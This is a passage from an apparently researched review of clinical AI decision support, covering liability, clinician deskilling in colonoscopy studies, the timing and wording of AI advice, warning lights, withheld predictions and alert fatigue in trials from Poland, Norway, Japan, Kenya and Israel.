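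Reducing the legal risk requires other measures. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling mock jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from 50 to about 33 per cent. A hospital that measured its AI's error rates on its own patients could provide these figures in court, and its clinicians could use them when deciding whether to trust a warning. The AMA also argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and that physicians shouldn't bear full responsibility for AI they had to use without physician oversight. If courts accepted this, a hospital would have a financial reason to make it easier for clinicians to reject wrong advice.

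Hospitals could also ask clinicians to record why they accepted a recommendation, as well as why they rejected one. Sokol advises this and says that "the system said so" should not count as a reason, and *Augmentation or erosion?* endorses both points. Agreeing with the AI would then involve as much paperwork as overruling it. A clinician who overruled the AI would also have a record, made at the time, of having considered its advice. That record might persuade a jury much as the radiologist's earlier reading did, although neither radiology experiment tested written reasons.

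Busy clinicians may paste the same reason into every record. Hospitals could limit this by asking for reasons only when a wrong decision would do serious harm, or when the clinician changed their mind after seeing the AI's advice. They would collect fewer reasons, but for the decisions where the AI's influence mattered most.

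## Loss of skill in clinicians who work with AI

Rules that protect clinicians who overrule an AI do little good if the clinicians can no longer tell when it is wrong. A radiologist needs the same skill to spot a cancer the software missed as she would to spot it without software. If she works with AI every day, she may use that skill less and gradually lose it, which researchers call deskilling.

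*From de-skilling to up-skilling*, an opinion article, warns that early-career physicians who rely too heavily on AI may never acquire essential skills. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing the same clinicians before and after a period of working with AI, but trainees are still learning and have no earlier level of skill to compare against. Researchers instead have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

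### How assistance could weaken a skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, particularly *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. The aim is largely to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, which is any growth on the lining.

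An endoscopist who relies on the boxes gets less practice at noticing a flat, pale adenoma behind a fold. She also gets less feedback on her own judgement, because if the box appears before she notices the adenoma, she never learns whether she would have found it alone. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a shift "skill reallocation" and argue that it isn't always harmful. An endoscopist who spends less effort watching every frame might spend more on exposing the whole lining to the camera.

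An endoscopist who works with AI may also search less. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. They infer that endoscopists wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. But an endoscopist who searches less may still have the skill to search. She could correct a lapse of attention the next day, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. Either would lower the number of adenomas she finds, so a fall in detection alone can't show which has happened.

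### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI during about three months before its introduction with those done without it during about three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction so that endoscopists had time to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

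Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The adenoma detection rate is a standard measure of quality because higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. For comparison, the researchers cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points.

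The study doesn't show that endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths after AI arrived. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards, and six cancers before and eight afterwards. There were too few of these growths to rule out a modest loss of skill.

#### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the decline.

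Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had more room for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall in adenoma detection after adjusting for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could do little to adjust for differences in the reasons for referral.

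The endoscopists may also have had a heavier workload, although the extra diagnostic work presumably replaced some screening. The researchers had no record of how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying.

The results with AI make the fall harder to interpret. On days with AI in the later period, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI in the autumn. If they had only become worse at spotting adenomas on the screen, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have become less careful about exposing the bowel lining. Less careful exposure would lower detection with or without AI, because the AI can mark only what the camera shows. The difference between the two rates could also be due to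 chance.

The size of the fall varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the rate fell further at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but not why the average of all four centres fell, unless rates across the group happened to be unusually high in the autumn.

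If AI did cause the fall, the trials that found a benefit from AI are also harder to interpret. A trial in these centres that compared only days with AI and days without it would have reported a gain of 2.9 percentage points with AI, from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, even though both rates were lower than before the centres began using AI.

Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex. But Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating". That seems right, since the study gives good reason to test for deskilling but can't establish it.

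### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

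| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Results hardly changed for the six experienced endoscopists, who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Three did worse after AI than before, and three did better. But the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

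Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This difference would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability. The studies also used different measures. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate excluded polyps under 5 mm, so a loss confined to the smallest growths could appear only in the Polish study.

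A Japanese study makes the temporary explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Taishi Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, endoscopists worked both with and without AI during the same period. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it in similar patients. Unaided detection didn't decline over the three years, and endoscopists who had high detection rates before AI kept improving in colonoscopies without it. However, the endoscopists also gained three years of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

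Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese results less favourably. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, which might mean that the AI's boxes distract them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers point out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and so were hard to overlook, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. The argument about size is persuasive, but only a randomised comparison could settle whether the AI distracted anyone. Such distraction would also be a separate problem from losing the skill to work without AI.

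### Trainees and whether AI can teach

The Polish study can't show what happens to trainees, because all its endoscopists were experienced. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who follow the AI's boxes won't learn to search systematically, as a good endoscopist does. They add that current AI doesn't warn trainees when they withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the lining unseen. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial suggesting that trainees might come to depend on AI, which could hide their poor skills until they had to work without it.

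AI could also help trainees learn. If it draws a box around an adenoma that a trainee has just passed over, the trainee gets immediate feedback, which a supervisor may be too busy to give. The trainee learns much less if the box appears before they have had a chance to look, because they haven't yet made a judgement to correct.

The Norwegian results are the most direct evidence on this. The inexperienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, clearly found more polyps while they had AI. Without AI afterwards, they still found polyps in more patients than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics. The final phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so the endoscopists might have improved even without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The study therefore provides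 no good evidence that AI taught them anything lasting or harmed their skills.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI had better quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. With only six people, one or two talented trainees could produce such a difference. The Japanese researchers also think their high detectors may have learned something from AI that they used without it, but every endoscopist in that study had access to AI, so there was no group without it for comparison.

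Surveys of clinicians' fears can't establish whether AI has reduced their skill, because clinicians may worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice one that has. The limbic reports a survey in which some respondents feared that AI would lead to over-reliance and too little training in polyp detection for new endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* presents an international survey of how specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes perceive the risk of losing skill. Such answers might help to predict whether clinicians would accept practice without AI.

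### A reason for less AI or for less supervision

People can use the possibility of deskilling to argue for opposite policies. Suppose an AI misses 50 cancers and the clinicians who check its work catch 20 of them. If their skill fell by a fifth, about as much as detection fell in Poland, they would catch 16. One response is to limit the use of AI so that clinicians can still catch 20. Ahmad is similarly cautious, saying that the Polish findings temper enthusiasm for rapid adoption.

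The other response is to stop relying on clinicians to catch the AI's errors. If their ability to do so declines the longer they work with AI, hospitals can't treat human review as a permanent safeguard, and the case for letting very accurate systems make some decisions alone becomes stronger. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says some people would not mind a loss of skill if more cancers were found overall, while others would reply that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

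The colonoscopy studies give little support to either side. They measured detection with the AI off, but both arguments depend on how well clinicians catch the AI's mistakes while it is running. An endoscopist may search carefully when she knows the AI is off, then overlook an unmarked polyp the next day because she trusts the AI to find it. Researchers could test how well endoscopists catch such misses by showing them recordings in which the AI had missed a polyp, once before they start using it and again after a year.

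### Proposed remedies

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. Neither letter reports a trial of these measures.

The Polish and Japanese studies come close to testing whether practice without AI preserves skill, though neither was designed to. After AI arrived in the Polish centres, endoscopists still did 47 per cent of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. In Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not fall. To find out whether practice helps, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians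 to different amounts of unaided practice and then test them all without AI.

Practice may help more if clinicians learn how they performed. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track results with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI can't hide a decline in unaided performance. This is sensible for a whole department, but one endoscopist would take too long to do enough unaided procedures. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before AI and 800 from afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of identifying a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the later period. A test on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas could give each endoscopist feedback much sooner. The feedback studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined don't show whether this would preserve skill, because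 they measured how well people decided with AI rather than how well they performed after losing it.

Clinicians could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which would make them practise on every case and show them where they differed from it. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework by Elmore and colleagues, who suggest that delaying the AI's advice may help maintain diagnostic skills. They list the effect on skill as something researchers still need to study. Delaying advice is easier with a mammogram, which a radiologist can read twice, than with a colonoscopy, where the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel again or let the software delay showing each box for a few seconds. A trainee who changes a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one learns the wrong lesson, so cases used for teaching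 should have independently confirmed diagnoses, for example from examining the removed tissue under a microscope.

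## Designing when and how advice is shown

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help them keep their skills, and it also affects the immediate decision. Other presentation choices affect that decision too, such as how the software words its advice, how much effort it takes to see the advice, and whether the advice interrupts the clinician. A hospital can often change these without replacing the AI.

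Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies on what makes such tools work. The reviewers looked separately at how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations and how well they perform with it. Clinicians may like a display and follow its advice more often without making better decisions.

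Each design can be judged using the earlier example of 100 patients with chest pain, in which the software alone was right about 20 patients and the physicians alone about 10. If a new display made physicians more sceptical of all advice and RAIR fell from 0.5 to 0.4, they would miss 2 more useful corrections. RSR would have to rise by 0.2 to offset this by preventing 2 harmful reversals. Scepticism is therefore likely to do more harm than good when the software is more accurate than the physicians, unless the reversals it prevents are much more dangerous than the errors physicians fail to correct.

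### Whose opinion comes first

The trial by Everett and colleagues in which GPT-4 often echoed physicians' diagnoses also compared showing the AI's advice before and after physicians made their own diagnosis. The 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, each had an hour for up to six written cases. The customised GPT-4 compared its analysis with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis.

In one arm, 27 physicians could read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers. Their first answers also served as the baseline for physicians working without AI.

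| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The article's summary gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, close to the AI's median score of 89.5. On either figure, the physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone, although the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

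In an earlier trial, Goh and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with ordinary GPT-4, and their physicians gained almost nothing from it. The model alone scored about as well in both trials, so a stronger model doesn't explain the better result in the later one. Everett and colleagues credit their design, which showed every physician the AI's analysis and didn't depend on skilful prompting. Experience may also have contributed, since 32 per cent of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one.

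Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion first made little difference to their overall score. Those who did scored 3.0 points higher (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This second result was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

#### The two arms received different advice

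Everett and colleagues can't attribute this difference to the order alone, because the AI echoed physicians in the second-opinion arm and so gave them fewer new ideas to consider. Those physicians might have scored above 82 per cent if the software had prevented the echoing.

The AI may not account for all of the second-opinion gain, because those physicians also had a second chance to think about each case, and no comparison group had a second chance without AI. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial that included such a group. In the trial, called ALLIANCE, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases and then consulted either a certified AI system or conventional search tools. The share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2 to 33.3 per cent with the AI and from 23.3 to 35.0 per cent with the search tools.

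Physicians in that trial took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 seconds with the search tools. The AI group gained 11 points, but ordinary search produced an equal gain, so a trial that measured only the AI group before and after would have made the improvement look specific to the AI. This problem is probably smaller for Everett and colleagues, whose physicians had already used conventional resources for their first answers.

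#### Why the better order depends on the software

Liu and colleagues, whose abstract Fitton reproduces, also found larger gains when clinicians didn't judge the case first. One would expect this if early advice influences clinicians more strongly and is usually right.

The same pull is harmful if the software is usually wrong when it disagrees with the physician. Suppose that physicians have a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6 when they see the advice early, and 0.4 and 0.8 when they answer first. For the 100 patients with chest pain, early advice leads to 80 right answers and late advice to 76. With a weaker product, there might be only 10 patients for whom the software is right and the physicians are wrong, and 20 for whom the reverse is true. Early advice then leads to 69 right answers and late advice to 70. With either product, early advice causes twice as many harmful reversals as late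 advice.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the AI is wrong. In the second-opinion arm, the number of perfect scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose from 61 to 88 out of 146 cases. Scores that fell nearly always dropped by a single point out of four.

AI can also make suggestions while a physician is still questioning the patient, as a voice-based system did in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The researchers reported both a gain in accuracy and a sign of over-reliance. A suggestion during the consultation can prompt a question the physician would have forgotten, while the patient is still there to answer it. It can also narrow the questioning, as the early diagnosis of a kidney stone did for the physician whose patient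 had a leaking aorta.

### Describing a finding or giving an instruction

An alert can report a finding, such as "low blood pressure and fast heart rate, sepsis likely", or recommend an action, such as "start intravenous fluids". If it reports only the finding, the clinician still has to decide whether to give this patient fluids, and so has a reason to consider whether the patient's kidneys can handle the fluid.

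In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) tested the difference in a web experiment. 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police for each one. The summaries varied the man's race and whether he was Muslim, but neither clearly affected decisions made without AI.

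The researchers then added advice from a deliberately biased AI that favoured calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the advice was an instruction, both clinicians and lay people sent the police to these men more often. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without the AI.

One explanation is that participants had to decide for themselves whether a flagged risk called for the police, and applied the same standard to everyone. But they may have found the flag easier to ignore, in which case the milder wording would weaken good advice as well as bad. The main comparison was whether race and religion affected the decision, so it doesn't measure how many useful corrections would be lost with the milder wording.

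Wording also has less effect once a hospital attaches a protocol to it, as with the sepsis flag in Adam Hart's emergency department.

### Making clinicians think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept advice. The software might require clinicians to answer first, so they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. It might also briefly delay its advice to give them time to think, or show it only on request, so they at least have to decide to look. All three designs are meant for clinicians who would otherwise accept the first plausible answer they see.

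The best-known test of forcing functions is a non-clinical study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong recommendations less often with forcing functions than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away.

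Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a hospital that chose its software by asking staff which version they liked might reject the safest one. The designs reduced over-reliance more among people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a program delays its advice, a clinician who uses it forty times a day may stop thinking during the delay and just wait.

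A small clinical experiment suggests that answering before seeing an AI's advice makes clinicians more sceptical of that advice in general. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to hear from anyone who could contradict it.

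If answering first lowered RAIR and raised RSR by 0.1 each, the physicians with the 100 chest-pain patients would lose 2 useful corrections and avoid only 1 harmful reversal. With a weaker AI, they could easily avoid more harmful reversals than the useful corrections they lost. The reluctance to accept corrections can be strong. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists recorded a rating first and then adopted only 10 per cent of the AI's useful corrections.

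Answering first doesn't always have this effect. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' second-opinion arm often improved their final diagnosis or next steps. They received written reasons and a critique of their own diagnoses, while the dermatologists saw only a rating. They also had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise each answer. Nobody has tested these features separately, so it isn't clear which, if any, overcomes the reluctance.

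In a study by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. That would add about half an hour a day for a doctor with twenty such patients. A clinic could limit the added time by requiring physicians to answer first only when a mistake would do serious harm.

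### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

Forcing functions apply equally to every recommendation, whereas a warning can direct attention to the ones most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 72 physicians trained in using AI. As in their earlier trial, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model, this time ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

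When physicians in the treatment group opened the recommendations, they saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. This "accuracy anchor" was meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. The design also included a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

In the registered plan by Qazi and colleagues, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100 per cent, and green only if all three models rate their confidence at 100 per cent. For example, if the usual accuracy is 85 per cent, ratings of 70, 80 and 90 average 80 and produce a red light, while ratings of 90, 95 and 100 average 95 and produce an orange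 one.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who did the scoring didn't know which group each physician was in. This is one of the few randomised tests of a remedy in physicians, and the result is encouraging.

#### Wrong advice and right advice

The average gain of 7.6 points doesn't show how the colour warnings affected each kind of advice. If they made no difference in the three cases with right advice, physicians must have gained about 15 points in the three with wrong advice. But a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice would produce almost the same average. In that case, physicians would have become more suspicious of all the AI's advice, which matters much more in a clinic where the AI is wrong about one patient in twenty than in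 a trial where it is wrong about half.

Suppose the 20-point gain in cases with wrong advice and the 5-point loss in cases with correct advice carried over to other cases. Physicians would gain an average of 7.5 points if the advice were wrong in half of the cases, but lose an average of 3.75 points if it were wrong in 5 per cent. A trial that reports the two kinds of case separately can rule out such a change from gain to loss.

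The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group received both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it varied between cases, unlike the accuracy figure.

The traffic light may also catch planted errors more easily than errors that models make unprompted. The researchers planted errors in recommendations written by ChatGPT-5.1, and three language models, including GPT-5.1, then judged them. A model can often spot an error that someone else has inserted, but it may be much worse at recognising a mistake it would have made itself. If all three models make the same mistake about a disease, the light could turn green for a wrong answer and make physicians more confident in it. Testing the traffic light on unprompted errors would show how serious this problem is.

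### Withholding doubtful advice

Software that can identify doubtful advice could also hide it. Clinicians can't follow a wrong recommendation they never see, and they don't have to spend time wondering what an orange light means. But some of the hidden recommendations would have been right.

In an experiment published in 2023, clinicians looked for knee ligament tears on MRI scans with and without an AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with it. Clinicians at every level of expertise made such mistakes. The researchers found that AI scores in a certain range were particularly likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. If that means 41.7 per cent fewer of these mistakes, total mistakes would fall by about 19 per cent.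 This figure does not account for the useful corrections that clinicians would lose.

Such estimates usually assume that clinicians who know the AI's answer has been withheld will decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients and chose treatments.

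The clinicians were right 66 per cent of the time without AI and 56 per cent of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the software hid those predictions and told the clinicians it had done so, they were right 64 per cent of the time. Withholding the predictions therefore prevented most of the drop in accuracy, although the confidence intervals were about 20 percentage points wide.

But the clinicians made different mistakes from those they made without AI. They missed 18 per cent more diagnoses and 35 per cent more treatments when they knew that the AI had withheld its prediction. They may have assumed that no prediction meant there was nothing to find, much as a radiologist may look less carefully when the software leaves an image unmarked. A message explaining why the prediction was withheld, such as "this patient is unlike those the program was tested on", might prevent that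 assumption, though this too needs testing.

Hiding the message as well as the prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because clinicians who normally see a prediction would notice its absence. Withholding advice still leaves the clinician to decide about every patient, unlike rules that assign whole cases to either the clinician or the AI.

### Alerts that interrupt

Advice that appears in the middle of other work takes attention away from that work. If most alerts are irrelevant, clinicians begin to dismiss them unread, which is called alert fatigue. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, which covers emergency and intensive care, lists alert fatigue, lack of trust and disrupted work among the reasons hospitals have struggled to get clinicians to use AI.

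The problem is older than modern AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts in the studies it reviewed. Many of these overrides were probably correct, since a doctor may already know about an interaction and be monitoring the patient for it. The danger is that clinicians also dismiss important warnings out of habit.

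A warning program that sends fewer alerts can protect more patients, even if it detects fewer cases. For example, a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and can set its program to be sensitive or selective.

| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 450 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 45 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that nurses act on | 40% | 80% |
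| Patients with sepsis treated because of an alert | 18 | 28 |

The sensitive setting looks better in a laboratory test because it finds 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis. On the ward, nurses would have to act on 62 per cent of its alerts to help as many patients as the selective setting does. However, the selective setting misses 15 patients with sepsis, and their nurses may be less vigilant if they trust the program to warn them. A hospital needs to know how its own staff respond before it chooses a threshold.

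Alerts may also work better if they make the right response easy. In a trial published in November 2025, 62 per cent of physicians chose an alternative when a decision support alert offered two or more appropriate ones, compared with 44 per cent when it offered only one. A doctor who can see a suitable replacement for a drug doesn't have to stop and look for one, so acting on the alert takes less effort. Forcing functions, by contrast, increase the effort needed to accept advice.

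#### Graded warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a system that interrupts clinicians only for serious concerns. It uses a language model to check the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red signals a possible danger, and the clinician has to look at the warning before going on. The clinician always acts first, and the AI then checks for problems.

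*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. These results made AI Consult one of the most promising systems in actual use, but errors in records are only a proxy for patient outcomes.

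A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured that directly. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients between April and July 2025, and its outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

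Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer if some clinics have sicker patients.

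The adjusted result amounts to about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but is compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. A large benefit would have been hard to find because about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure without the AI. A modest benefit could still be worth having, since the AI cost about 4 US cents per patient and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

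As in the earlier study, officers with the AI wrote better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note in the AI group. But the AI responds to what officers write, so they may have learned to write fuller notes without changing what they did for the patient. They prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs no more accurately than officers without the AI.

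Officers without the AI may also have learned from it earlier. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers its use in Penda's clinics between February and October 2024, well before the trial. Anything officers remembered from that period would make the two groups more alike.

#### What officers did with red warnings

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. The experts rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed all of the advice in only 195 cases, part of it in 573 and none of it in 232. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716.

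Making a warning hard to miss evidently doesn't make clinicians act on it. Some officers may have disagreed with the advice, lacked the recommended test or drug, or had patients who couldn't pay for it. Under-use of good advice seems a bigger problem here than over-reliance, because the warnings were seldom wrong. These figures are not quite a RAIR, though, because advice can be appropriate even when the officer's original plan was acceptable, and following part of it may have been enough to correct the error.

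### Advice that clinicians have to open

A hospital can avoid interruptions altogether by showing the AI's advice only when clinicians ask for it. This also works as a mild forcing function, since clinicians have to decide to ask, but they may stop asking.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August, reports a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in an emergency department in Haifa, Israel. Yesil (2026) gives the main figures in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 per cent of opportunities.

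The odds that a physician opened the software fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who had a 68 per cent chance of opening it for the next patient at the start of a shift would have about a 36 per cent chance after four hours and a 13 per cent chance after eight. Fatigue probably also makes physicians more prone to mistakes, so they may be skipping the software when they most need it.

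Yesil attributes the fall in use over the four weeks to tiredness during shifts, but a decline within shifts is different from a decline across weeks. Physicians work the late part of shifts every week, so tiredness then can't explain why they used the system less in the fourth week than in the first, unless shifts became longer or busier. They may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or learned which patients it was useful for. The second explanation has some support, because they were much more likely to use the system for radiology consultations than for others. Using it for fewer patients would be sensible if they had kept it for the difficult ones.

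The pilot found no clear effect on how fast patients moved through the department. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. Technion UK (2026) reports the developers' claim that SHAKED has cut time to admission by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Both accounts could be correct, because time to admission differs from total length of stay, but the comparison between units does not support savings of that size.

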